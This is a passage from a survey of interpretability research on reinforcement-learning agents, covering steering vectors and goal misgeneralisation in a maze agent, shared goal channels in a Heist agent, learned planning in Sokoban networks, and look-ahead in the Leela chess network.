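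The edit works worst for squares far from the usual route to the top-right corner. Activations copied from a maze with cheese in the bottom right had the same weakness, and in most of the examples the mouse went to the top right anyway. Mini and colleagues later measured P and found that it falls as mazes get larger, contrary to Turner's early impression that mice in small mazes were harder to redirect. Real cheese on a square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of using the cheese's position that the team did not find.

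### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

The team's other method needs no knowledge of individual channels. It uses a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that a researcher adds to or subtracts from a network's activations to change its behaviour without retraining. Write A(maze, cheese, position) for the 32,768 activations of the middle layer. The cheese vector is the difference that the cheese makes when the mouse is at its starting square:

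v_cheese = A(maze, cheese, start) − A(maze, no cheese, start)

At every later step, the researcher replaces the activations with

A′ = A(maze, cheese, current position) + α · v_cheese

and lets the rest of the network run as usual. Setting α to −1 subtracts the vector. Turner and colleagues explain it with a layer of only two units. If the activations are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the cheese vector is (1, 1).

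At the starting square, subtracting (1, 1) from (1, 3) gives (0, 2), which is what the network would compute with no cheese in the maze, so the subtraction has to work there. Once the mouse has moved, the activations are different, say (2, 5), and subtracting the same vector gives (1, 4). The algebra doesn't guarantee that the network would compute (1, 4) there without cheese, or even that the mouse would still move sensibly.

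Over 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly lowered the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square, and the mouse mostly carried on towards the top right. Random numbers of a similar size made its moves incoherent, so the effect depends on the vector's direction as well as its size. A vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. But adding the vector did not make the mouse more likely to go to the cheese.

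Turner derived a second vector after Grietzer noticed that the mouse was more drawn to the corner when a path led all the way into it. He took a maze, opened such a path, and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

v_corner = A(maze with the path, cheese, start) − A(original maze, cheese, start)

The paper's main text reverses the mazes in this formula, but its appendix matches Turner's order. Adding the vector made the mouse more likely to go to the extreme top right, including in some mazes where it normally stopped short. Subtracting it had almost no effect, and Turner could not explain why. In one maze, adding half the vector had a slight effect and adding the whole vector had a strong one. Adding five times the vector did little more, and adding twenty times the vector ruined the policy. A vector from one maze often worked in others, but one from a small maze sent the mouse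 to the middle of a larger one.

Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector at the same time made the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the corner. Turner then tried the cheese vector on Langosco's other networks. It worked in all those that ever went out of their way for cheese, although the result for the second network was ambiguous because it so rarely did. The method therefore doesn't depend on one particular training run, but all the networks share one design and one game, so these successes are weak evidence about other agents. The same arithmetic later became a common way to steer language models.

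### A belief or a motivation?

The team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. A commenter on the forum post objected that the channel might just hold the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. A hungry person who is told that lunch is in a different room will walk there, but still wants the same thing.

A team member replied that "motivation" was shorthand for whatever part of the computation pulls the mouse towards a target, which is normally the cheese. They argued that every motivation consists of simple operations that don't look like motivation individually, so a channel that supplies the target is part of the motivation. They also pointed out that the cheese channels are not all interchangeable. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but channel 42 affects the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. Each channel might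 therefore start a slightly different cheese-seeking computation.

The reader accepted that motivation must reduce to simple parts but still thought the distinction mattered for control. An advanced agent might make such complicated plans that nobody could predict how changing its beliefs would affect its behavior. If another part of the network held its values, editing that part would be more dependable. The team member agreed that this kind of editing was unlikely to be a practical way to control advanced AI, and said the main interest was learning how training produces goals.

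Most of the evidence favours the belief reading, at least for the cheese vector. Grietzer suggested early on that subtracting the vector signals that there is no cheese at that spot. This would explain why the vector works only for cheese in nearly the same place, and why adding it does nothing, since the mouse can already see the cheese. Mini and colleagues compared the mouse's behaviour after subtraction with its behaviour in the same maze without cheese, and often found no difference. The behaviour did differ in a few mazes, so subtracting the vector mostly hides the cheese but also has some other effect.

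The single-activation edit fits the belief reading too. The mouse often ignores cheese far from the corner, whether the cheese is real or false.

No experiment on these networks could completely settle whether the channels hold a belief about the cheese's position or an attraction to it, because the mouse uses that position only to go there. A researcher would need an agent that sometimes has to avoid the cheese. For example, a coloured border could show whether touching the cheese will earn a reward or a penalty. After training, the researcher would find the channels that track the cheese and write a false position into them. If the channels hold a belief, the mouse should approach the false position when the border signals a reward and avoid it when the border signals a penalty, whereas an attraction should make it approach in both cases.

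Another reader proposed a test that takes less work: subtracting the cheese vector at each layer. At the input, subtraction erases the cheese from the picture. The first layer where subtraction fails would suggest where the network stops decoding the picture and starts computing its moves.

### From the cheese's position to a direction

In *200 COP in MI*, Nanda suggested thinking of an agent's network as three parts, by analogy with a nervous system. Sensory neurons extract facts from the picture, others analyse those facts, and motor neurons turn the result into an action. The cheese channels look sensory. In July 2023, a participant in ARENA, a training programme for alignment researchers, found something like motor neurons in the same network.

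The participant built two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the way to the cheese was up in one and right in the other, and compared the activations in the last convolutional layer. Channel 121 stood out among the channels that differed. When its activations added up to more than 30 and the cheese was in the region where it was placed during training, the way to the cheese was almost always up, and the mouse went up. When the total was that high but the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time, usually moving away from the cheese. Channel 73 had the same relation to moving right. When its total was high and the cheese was outside the training region, the mouse went right 98% of the time, although the cheese lay that way only 33% of the time.

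To check that channel 121 causes the upward moves, the participant set it to zero in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse then found the cheese 52% of the time, compared with 40% before. This confirms that the channel pushes the mouse up, but it is weaker evidence that the channel is the source of the wrong goal. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner, so it rarely needs to go up in these mazes, and weakening any upward push would help. Channel 121 may only be passing on a decision computed in earlier layers.

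Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, took a different approach to Langosco's maze agent, using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output. In a maze with no cheese, the mouse chose to go up with a probability above 80%, which could mean that it had learned to favour that direction. But in a maze where the way to the corner was to the left, it went left with a probability of 96%, so at least there it was heading for the corner. They also considered whether the corner was a stopping point on the way to the cheese. But when they put the mouse in the corner and the cheese at the bottom left, the mouse took the direct route to the cheese with a probability below 10%. Each result comes from a single maze picked by hand, so these tests are more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

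Nobody in this line of work has explained how the network combines the cheese's position, the walls and its tendency to head for the corner into a choice of direction.

### Agents with more than one goal

The maze contains one object worth finding, so it can't show how a network chooses between several. A master's student at the University of Cape Town studied that question in another Procgen game, Heist, in which the agent collects up to three keys (blue, then green, then red) to open locks on the way to a gem. The student's summary of the thesis dates from November 2025 or later, since it includes an illustration made with Nano Banana Pro, an image generator that Google released that month.

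The student trained a smaller network, with five convolutional layers instead of 15, for about 800 million steps. In a T-shaped maze, the student recorded the activations along one route four times, with a different object at the end each time. The same channels responded to all four objects, at different levels. Their activations rose and fell together along the route, with average correlations of 0.956 in the third convolutional layer and 0.931 in the fourth. If the network had a blue-key channel and a gem channel, different channels should have become active.

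If the level of activation determines the target, adding one number to every activation in a layer might change it. The student tested this in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. Without any change, the agent took the blue key first in 93% of runs, as it was trained to. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the fourth convolutional layer sent it to the green key in 94%, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52%. Steering vectors like the cheese vector were much less effective in this network.

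The student attributes the result to what the summary calls spatial gating. Strongly negative activations cover the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and when the agent collects an object, the activations in that region jump to near zero. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. If this is right, adding a positive number to the whole layer would make its activations resemble those from a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next.

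The student could test this explanation more directly by setting activations to zero in one region, which should remove the signal that the agent has a reason to go there. In the cross-shaped maze, the agent avoided such regions every time, even though the paths stayed open and regardless of which object was in the region. Zeroing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to keep the agent out in every trial. Since zero is within the normal range of these activations, this is stronger evidence than the 4.8 offset, which may push the network into a state it never reaches in play.

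The gating account doesn't explain everything. The student was unsure why a negative offset leads to the red key, but in the second layer a positive offset of just 0.3 sent the agent to the red key in 75% of runs. The study also doesn't separate belief from motivation, since an agent that goes for the green key may simply have been given a false belief that it already has the blue one.

The student also checked whether superposition was hiding a separate feature for each object in the shared channels. They trained SAEs with four times as many features as channels, and the network kept nearly all of its performance when it ran on the SAEs' reconstructions. But the SAE features responded to several objects at different levels, just as the original channels did, so they revealed no new structure. This is evidence against hidden object-specific features, though an SAE of another size or design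 might find some.

The two studies don't support the conclusion that networks with one goal give it dedicated channels while networks with several goals share them. The Heist network is much smaller, and a network with fewer channels may have to share them. More importantly, the cheese is the only collectable object in the maze game, so Turner's team couldn't test whether channel 55 would also respond to a key. The Heist results also come from one network, mostly at a single point in its training.

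*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports less encouraging results from a more complicated agent. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained to survive, fight and craft tools in a Minecraft-like game called Craftax. Linear probes could predict its likely goals from its activations, but probes on the raw observations did just as well, so there was no evidence that the activations held a separate record of the goal. Using the probes' directions as steering vectors also failed to make the agent pursue different goals.

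Copying weights from fine-tuned agents worked better. The researcher fine-tuned copies of the agent on narrow tasks, such as hunting cows, then transferred the most important weight changes to the original. Changing between 500 and 50,000 of its 5 million weights was enough for the original to match the fine-tuned agent on its task. The researcher interpreted these weights as reflexes tied to particular goals, because there was no sign of a general goal that could be redirected to other targets.

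Other agents do seem to have a readable record of their goals. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes networks that learned only to predict an agent's next action. A linear probe on their activations could identify the agent's current subgoal, with confidence that increased as the agent took more steps. However, these networks have to infer the subgoal from another agent's behaviour, so tracking it helps them predict the next action. The Craftax agent, by contrast, could usually tell what to do next from what was in front of it.

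### How far is problem 8.5 answered?

Problem 8.5 is to take a published case of goal misgeneralisation and "concretely figure out what's going on". Researchers have partly done this for the mouse and the cheese. They know which channels carry the cheese's position, can change the mouse's course by editing them, and have found channels near the output that push the mouse in particular directions. They have not found where the network represents the corner as a target, or what determines whether the mouse heads for the corner or the cheese when the two conflict.

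They also can't yet explain why training left the mouse with both tendencies. The ARENA participant guessed that it first learned to go to the corner, then began to learn about the cheese, and stopped changing once it was earning full reward, with the old habit still in place. Brown and Young (2026) give this guess some support in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on one or more tasks in sequence, in over 100 different ways, and found that goals from early training can persist and influence later ones. Their evidence comes from behaviour in new environments, so it makes the guess more plausible but doesn't show that it is true of this network.

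Another of Langosco's examples has been explained more fully. An agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently because it had learned the goal's colour rather than its shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents on a simplified version of the task and tested them in more than 10 million episodes. They concluded that the agents detect the goal through one of the image's three colour channels. This explanation is concrete, but it came from training and testing many agents rather than tracing a circuit through one of them.

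The maze project also suggests that a small group could make real progress on the problem in a few months. Nanda commented on the original proposal, and Turner had the cheese vector working in January 2023, only weeks after the first of the 2022 posts. The vector was the team's first idea for editing the network, which was the first network they looked at and one they didn't have to train. Explaining the network fully has proved harder. A full explanation should let researchers predict from the network's internals when the mouse will abandon the cheese, but the team's best predictions, which are about 84% accurate, still come from distances measured on the maze.

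## Do game-playing agents plan, and how was it found out?

Researchers found a representation of the cheese's position in the maze agent, but no plan for reaching it. In a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, researchers have since read out whole sequences of future moves and traced much of the computation that produces them.

Reinforcement-learning researchers have usually said that an agent plans only if it has a world model, a simulator of its environment in which it can try out moves before making one. By that definition, a model-free agent can't plan, whatever its network learns to do, because it has no world model. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the definition with three testable conditions. The agent must form plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions, and evaluate them by predicting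 their consequences. The plans must also influence what it does.

An agent that always walks clockwise around a room does not plan, although a probe could easily predict where it will be in ten steps. Finding future moves in a network's activations is therefore not enough to show planning. A researcher also has to show that the network drops plans that would fail, and that editing a plan changes the agent's behaviour.

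### Reading a plan in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small warehouse. It cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

Guez and colleagues designed the network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in 2019. Its memory carries over from one move to the next and has the same layout as the board. In the version that Bush and colleagues trained, each of the 8 × 8 squares has its own 32 activations in each of three layers. Before every move, the network runs through the three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. Nothing in the design simulates the game. Even so, DRC agents outperformed MuZero, a well-known agent with a learned world model, and they solved more levels if researchers made them stand still for a few steps first. Both results suggested planning, but a complicated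 set of rules of thumb might also have produced them.

Bush and colleagues trained their agent for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3% of unseen levels. They then trained probes to predict two things about each square on the board. The first is whether the agent will later step onto the square and, if so, from which direction. The second is whether the agent will push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction. The five possible predictions for each are up, down, left, right and never. A probe reads only the 32 activations for its square, so it has 32 × 5 = 160 weights.

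These probes did far better than probes that read the picture of the board. The comparison matters because some future moves are obvious from the board, and a probe might have just learned to guess them. Also giving the probes the neighbouring squares' activations barely helped, so the network seems to store its plan for each square at that square.

The probes' predictions, drawn on the board as arrows, usually form routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the arrows first led a box through a corridor where the agent could not have got behind it to push, then changed as the network ran, and a few ticks later showed a longer route that worked. In others, two boxes had routes to the same target until one route switched to a different target. Bush and colleagues take this as evidence that the network evaluates its plans. But they chose or built these levels by hand, so the examples show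 that such corrections happen but not how often.

Two larger tests support the same reading. In the first, the researchers held the agent still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the probes' predictions of its later moves became steadily more accurate. In the second, they built levels with a trap, where one box and target sit side by side at the entrance to a corridor and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target looks good but permanently blocks the corridor.

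If the network searches backwards from the far end, it should need more time for longer corridors, and it did. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra waiting steps when corridors were 2 squares long, and one more step for each longer set of corridors, up to three steps at 14 squares. A learned rule against blocking corridors would not obviously take more time to apply to a longer corridor.

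### Changing the plan

To find out whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues wrote false ones into the network. They used the probes' own weights:

g′ = g + w_k

Here g is the set of 32 activations at one square, and w_k is the set of 32 weights the probe uses to score answer k. Adding the weights for "never", for example, makes the activations look more like those of a square the agent will never enter.

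The test used 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route, which excluded edits that merely confused it.

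| Layer edited | Agent's route changed | Same, with random vectors | Box's route changed | Same, with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors of a similar size redirected the agent about 30% of the time, though this rate varied greatly between sets of random vectors. Some of the effect on the agent's route may therefore come from any disturbance to the short route. But the gap between the columns is wide, and the decoded plans changed to match the new route, which random disturbance wouldn't explain.

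The plans also appear in training alongside the ability to benefit from extra time. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million. The copies in which probes could read the plans well were also the ones that solved more levels when given extra time before acting.

A DRC's memory has the same shape as the board, which probably makes planning on a grid easier to learn. Preliminary results were similar for a ResNet, which has no memory between moves. Its plans for boxes became clearer up to about the tenth of its 24 blocks, and its plans for the agent's own steps up to about the sixteenth, as if it planned the pushes first. Results were weaker for a DRC agent in a version of Pac-Man. Looking for the agent's future steps in the original way found little, and the search worked only when limited to the next 16 steps.

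### How the network builds its plans

A probe can show that a plan exists without showing where it came from. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied that question in another DRC network, trained for 2 billion steps. They inspected all 96 channels across its three layers by hand and found that they could read the plan without probes. In some channels, a high activation at a square means that a box on that square will move right. Other channels encode the other directions or the agent's own steps.

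Of the 96 channels, 59 are called path channels. Among these, 20 hold the routes of boxes, 10 hold the agent's route, and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37 channels, 16 hold the next move or the positions of objects, and 21 have no known meaning.

To check this division, the researchers erased the information the channels carried over from the previous step. Erasing it from the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing it from the other 37 lowered the share by 10.5%. Because the path group is larger, they also tested a random 37 of its channels, and this still lowered the share by 41.3%.

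Editing the channels by hand also controlled the agent better than editing with probes. Changing the channels for the agent's steps produced the intended next move 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for probes. For boxes, the success rates were 86.3% and 82.5%. Taufeeque and colleagues think that probes put some weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan, and that editing those channels does nothing useful.

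Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover about steps 10 to 50. The network needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the earlier one is finished, then moves into a short-term channel.

The network builds its plan from both ends. When a level begins, the first layers activate path channels next to the boxes and the targets. Small grids of weights, called kernels, then copy these activations from square to square. Some kernels extend a route forward from a box, and others extend it backward from a target. Both kinds include kernels for straight lines and for corners, and the straight-line kernels have larger weights. Walls and other obstacles cause negative activations in the path channels, and the same kernels carry these back along a route and weaken it. Where two directions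 compete for a square, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one remains.

A small level shows how this works. The weights here are invented, and the real network's are far more complicated.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | box | floor | floor |
| **2** | floor | wall | target |

The agent can stand on open floor above and to the left of these squares, and there is a wall below them. The box needs at least three pushes, two to the right and one down. Only the order right, right, down avoids the wall at b2.

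Suppose routes extend both forward and backward, with a weight of 0.5 in a straight line and 0.3 around a corner. The input is +1 in the "right" and "down" channels at a1, where the box is, and +1 in "down" at c1, because a push down from there reaches the target. It is −1 in "right" at b2, because of the wall.

| Channel and square | Start | After tick 1 | After tick 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right" at b1 | 0 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.8 | |
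| "Right" at a2 | 0 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.2 | |
| "Right" at a1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4 |
| "Down" at a1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 0.3 × (−0.2) = 0.94 |

In the first tick, b1 receives 0.5 from the box, whose route continues straight, and 0.3 from the target, whose route turns a corner at c1. Square a2 receives 0.3 from the box but −0.5 from the wall. In the second tick, both results reach the box's square. If each channel there subtracts the other, "right" ends at 0.46 and "down" at −0.46, so the agent pushes the box right. If b2 were open floor, its value would have started at +1 and "down" at a1 would have reached 1.24. The wall has therefore already counted against the first push down, although that push alone would not have hit it.

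### Testing the explanation

Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of these steps by changing them. In one 20 × 20 level, a route growing back from the target took a wrong turn and ran into a wall. Negative activations spread back along it, and another route, starting from an earlier fork, replaced it. When the researchers made the activations at the wall positive, the wrong route remained and continued through the wall.

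They repeated this in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had suddenly lost more than half its strength next to a negative activation. Making the negative activation positive prevented the loss 85.1% of the time in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. Competition between directions also produces negative activations in the short-term channels, which may explain the lower figure. How bad plans disappear in those channels is still not fully explained.

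Another experiment tested how the network chooses between routes. The researchers gave it two unfinished routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing its last two squares. The network completed both and kept the longer one, whose activations were stronger. When the long route lacked three squares and the short one lacked two, the network kept the short one. Training penalised every step, so the shorter route was the better choice in both cases, but the network does not measure length. It selects routes that connect early and strongly, which are normally the short ones because routes grow one square at a time.

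The last test used boards larger than the 10 × 10 ones, including the outer wall, on which the network had trained. On much larger boards, its routes faded after 10 to 15 squares. If the kernels carry the plan from square to square, slightly larger weights should carry it further, so Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update the network's hidden state by 1.2. The network then solved zigzag levels of up to 25 × 25 squares, where it had previously failed above 15 × 15. It also solved a 40 × 40 version of the level with the wrong turn, which it had previously failed at 30 × 30. The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40 × 40 level as 1.4, but its appendix reports 1.2 and shows the plan looping at 1.4.

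This is good evidence for the explanation, because it led to a specific repair for a failure outside the training conditions. Multiplying all the network's weights did not work as well. However, the network's final stage only fits 10 × 10 boards, so a small probe had to choose the moves on larger ones.

The researchers found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting points. The competition between directions developed in the main network after about 19 million steps, less than 1% of its training. The researchers can't yet explain what determines when the network leaves one box to work on another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the whole plan for no good reason.

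Problem 8.14 was to find evidence for or against planning in a small agent of this kind. The two studies provide strong evidence for planning, and the second also explains much of the algorithm, which the problem did not require.

### From chess concepts to look-ahead

In chess, a network that plans must account for its opponent's moves. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero normally combine a neural network with a separate program that searches possible sequences of moves, so strong play by the whole system doesn't show that the network itself looks ahead.

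Nanda wanted people to extend McGrath and colleagues' search for human chess concepts in AlphaZero. As *200 COP in MI* recounts, McGrath's team also applied their probes during training, found that many concepts appeared quite suddenly, and compared the order in which they appeared with the history of human chess. Schut and colleagues later looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players did not already have. They used example positions to teach some of these to four grandmasters, who got better at solving positions of the same kind. This is an unusually demanding check on an interpretation, since a meaningless pattern would be hard to learn from. But neither project examined whether the network considers future moves.

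Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, did so for Leela. They used only the policy network, which takes one position as input and gives each legal move a probability. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It processes the 64 squares of the board much as a language model processes words, so each square has its own activations, as in the Sokoban network.

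In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. They count each player's move separately, so the checkmate is the third move. If the network chooses the knight move because of the checkmate, information about h4 should affect that choice, even though no piece moves there until the third move.

The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and removed those that a smaller version of Leela could solve, since rules of thumb might be enough for them. They also removed those that Leela got wrong, because they wouldn't know which future moves to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained. Activation patching requires matched pairs of positions, so they made many small random changes to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, and kept the changes that strongly affected Leela's choice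 of move but hardly affected the smaller network's.

In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 squares that had no special role in each puzzle lowered the log odds by 0.55, which would reduce 50% only to about 37%.

They also found how the information travels. A transformer moves information between squares with attention heads, each of which has a weight for every pair of squares. One head in the twelfth layer often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Setting the weight for that pair of squares to zero, out of about 1.5 million weights in the network, lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights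 to zero together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads seem to compute the effects of future moves. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 heads whose attention follows knight moves, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In the example, they blocked the rook heads from moving information out of h4, so that later layers could not account for the effects of a rook there. The equivalent intervention lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the other puzzles. A probe predicted the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

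These results are strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in the puzzles tested, but weaker evidence about its ordinary play because of how the puzzles were selected. In 83% of them, the first two moves landed on the same square, usually because one side sacrificed a piece and the other took it, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were weaker in puzzles without this pattern. The study also followed only one line of play in each puzzle. Bush and colleagues' definition of planning requires evaluating alternatives, which an agent need not do to consider one good continuation.

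In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) addressed part of this gap, finding that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it processes several possible move sequences instead of just one. How much it does this depends heavily on the position.

### When look-ahead doesn't decide the move

A network can compute the right move at an intermediate layer and still play another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found this in Leela using the logit lens, which passes each layer's activations directly to the network's output stage to show what move it would have played if it had stopped there. Playing strength rose from an Elo rating of 351 at the input to 1,117 after layer 11 and 2,268 at the end, which means much of the improvement came in the last few layers.

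In some puzzles, however, a middle layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, almost half of which end in checkmate. Once someone plays the correct first move, the network finds the rest of the winning sequence, so it has the necessary knowledge.

They repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found much the same signs of look-ahead. A probe could still predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solves. They favour the explanation that the late layers have learned a bias towards safe play. The correct moves in these puzzles are mostly checks and captures, and 87.3% of the puzzles involve a sacrifice. The network usually replaced the correct move with a quiet one.

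To test this, they used steering vectors so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. With the best setting, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had failed before and failed 129 it had solved before.

The steering result supports the explanation but doesn't rule out others. The same setting also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, where there was no correct answer to restore. Steering may work partly by making the network more aggressive in general, which helps in puzzles because the winning move is often a sacrifice. The evidence that look-ahead continues in the forgotten puzzles is more convincing than the evidence about what overrides it.

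Leela learns to imitate the results of a search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so a badly chosen training objective does not explain the forgetting. A preference for safety is probably useful in most games, but the network seems to apply it even in the rare positions where the safe move is wrong.

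### What remains of the chess and Go problems

In Problem 8.1, Nanda suggested repeating part of McGrath's study, this time on Leela, but the follow-up has taken a different form. None of the Leela studies here begins by breaking the activations into additive patterns and naming them. Sandmann and colleagues come closest, because they describe each layer using an older chess program's numerical measures of king safety and threats. But they apply these measures to the moves each layer prefers, whereas McGrath and colleagues looked for concepts in the activations themselves.

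Researchers have made more progress on problem 8.4, finding out how Leela computes a feature. Jenner and colleagues identified attention heads that carry information about a future move and showed that the network depends on them. They did not explain how those heads come to attend to the right squares, which is hard to find out because an unusual component in Leela adjusts the attention weights using the activations of the whole board. The Sokoban explanation is much more complete because it covers the weights that create the plan.

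Problem 8.2 has had at least one serious attempt for Go. In 2023 Haoxing Du studied how Leela Zero, a Go program stronger than any human, handles ladders. A ladder is a long chase across the board whose outcome can depend on a single distant stone, so ladders are a natural place to search for look-ahead. Du also applied the logit lens to the network, although Sandmann and colleagues note that this analysis only measured how far the layers' predictions differed. None of this work directly helps with problem 8.3, which is to train and study a small AlphaZero on a game such as tic-tac-toe. A complete explanation would be more realistic there than in Leela, because a researcher could list every position and check each claim against the perfect move.

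### Planning or a collection of heuristics?

Simple rules can together produce planning, as they do in a conventional search program. Every kernel in the Sokoban network is a local rule, for example that a box moving right will probably continue to the right. A sceptic could therefore accept all these findings and still call what the networks have learned heuristics, but it is more useful to ask whether the rules together compute the consequences of actions in situations that training did not cover.

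The Sokoban network often passes that test. Bush and colleagues removed the agent from the board, which never happened in training, and the network still formed routes from boxes to targets. It did the same in levels with five or six boxes. When a wall appeared across a planned route, the network found another. But when a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route, the network kept its old plan in some levels. It seems to have a real but limited planning method.

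Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that itself pursues an objective through internal reasoning. They argue that the path activations act as a learned measure of value, which differs from the training reward because it ignores route length. Whether they are right depends on what counts as an objective. The activations do rank routes and determine which one the agent takes. But the network doesn't represent its preference for short routes as a goal anywhere, and the preference results only from how fast routes grow. Someone who thinks an optimiser must represent what it is optimising could reasonably say the network only partly qualifies.

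The forgotten puzzles are evidence that Leela uses both look-ahead and heuristics, and that the two sometimes lead to different moves.

Behaviour alone is weaker evidence of planning. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained model-free agents in ForageWorld, a 96 × 96 landscape where an agent has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators while seeing only a 9 × 11 area around itself. The agents first explored in widening loops and later returned directly to food they had found. When choosing where to return, they tended to avoid places where they had met more predators. An agent without memory between steps did much worse.

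Simmons-Edler and colleagues fairly describe this as planning-like. The agents clearly remember places and weigh several needs, but a rule such as "when hungry, go to the safest food you remember" could produce similar behaviour without comparing sequences of future actions. The researchers also trained decoders to predict an agent's later position from its activations, but decoding alone can't show that the agent uses this information to choose its actions. In some of the experiments, they explicitly trained the network to track its own position, so those agents did not develop all of their spatial information spontaneously. An experiment like the Sokoban one, with a false destination written into the agent's memory, would be a stronger test of planning.

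Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, approach the question with a proof. They consider an agent that can take on many different goals, each made up of as many as n steps in sequence. For each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The theorem says that anyone who can observe which actions the agent chooses for different goals can work out the probability P that an action leads from one state to another. The error in the estimate P̂ has a limit:

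|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose that P is 0.5 and the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, so δ is 0.5. If it can do this for goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most √(0.5 / 50) = 0.1. With goals of only two steps, the limit is √(0.5 / 0.5) = 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

The proof gives the agent goals that it can meet in either of two ways, and the agent's choice shows which way it treats as more likely to succeed. One could learn a gambler's opinion of a biased coin the same way, by offering a choice between a bet on "at most k heads in 100 tosses" and a bet on "more than k heads", and noting the value of k at which the gambler switches.

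The theorem rules out one version of the heuristics view, in which an agent becomes good at a very wide range of long tasks without learning how its environment works. It doesn't show that an agent this capable plans. A model of the environment can be recovered from the agent's choices, but the network might never run that model forward to compare actions. An enormous collection of heuristics would also contain a world model in this sense if it handled every goal well enough.

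Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action needs no world model. Their main theorem assumes that the agent can reach any state from any other. A Sokoban agent has a single kind of goal and can't undo a push into a corner, so the theorem does not apply to it. Researchers had to examine the weights to discover that its network had learned part of a model of the game, in the kernels that move a planned box from one square to the next.

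## What became of the other reinforcement-learning problems?

The maze, Sokoban, chess and Go studies concern six of Nanda's 21 reinforcement-learning problems. The other 15 drew less follow-up, and much of it addressed slightly different questions from Nanda's.

### CoinRun and the gridworlds

Problem 8.7 is whether a researcher could have predicted from a CoinRun agent's internals that it would run past the coin. *Understanding RL Vision*, from 2020, had already supplied most of the tools. The agent in that paper is a small convolutional network trained for about 2 billion steps. It takes one 64 × 64 image at a time and has no memory. The only reward is for collecting the coin, so the value function roughly estimates the chance of finishing the level.

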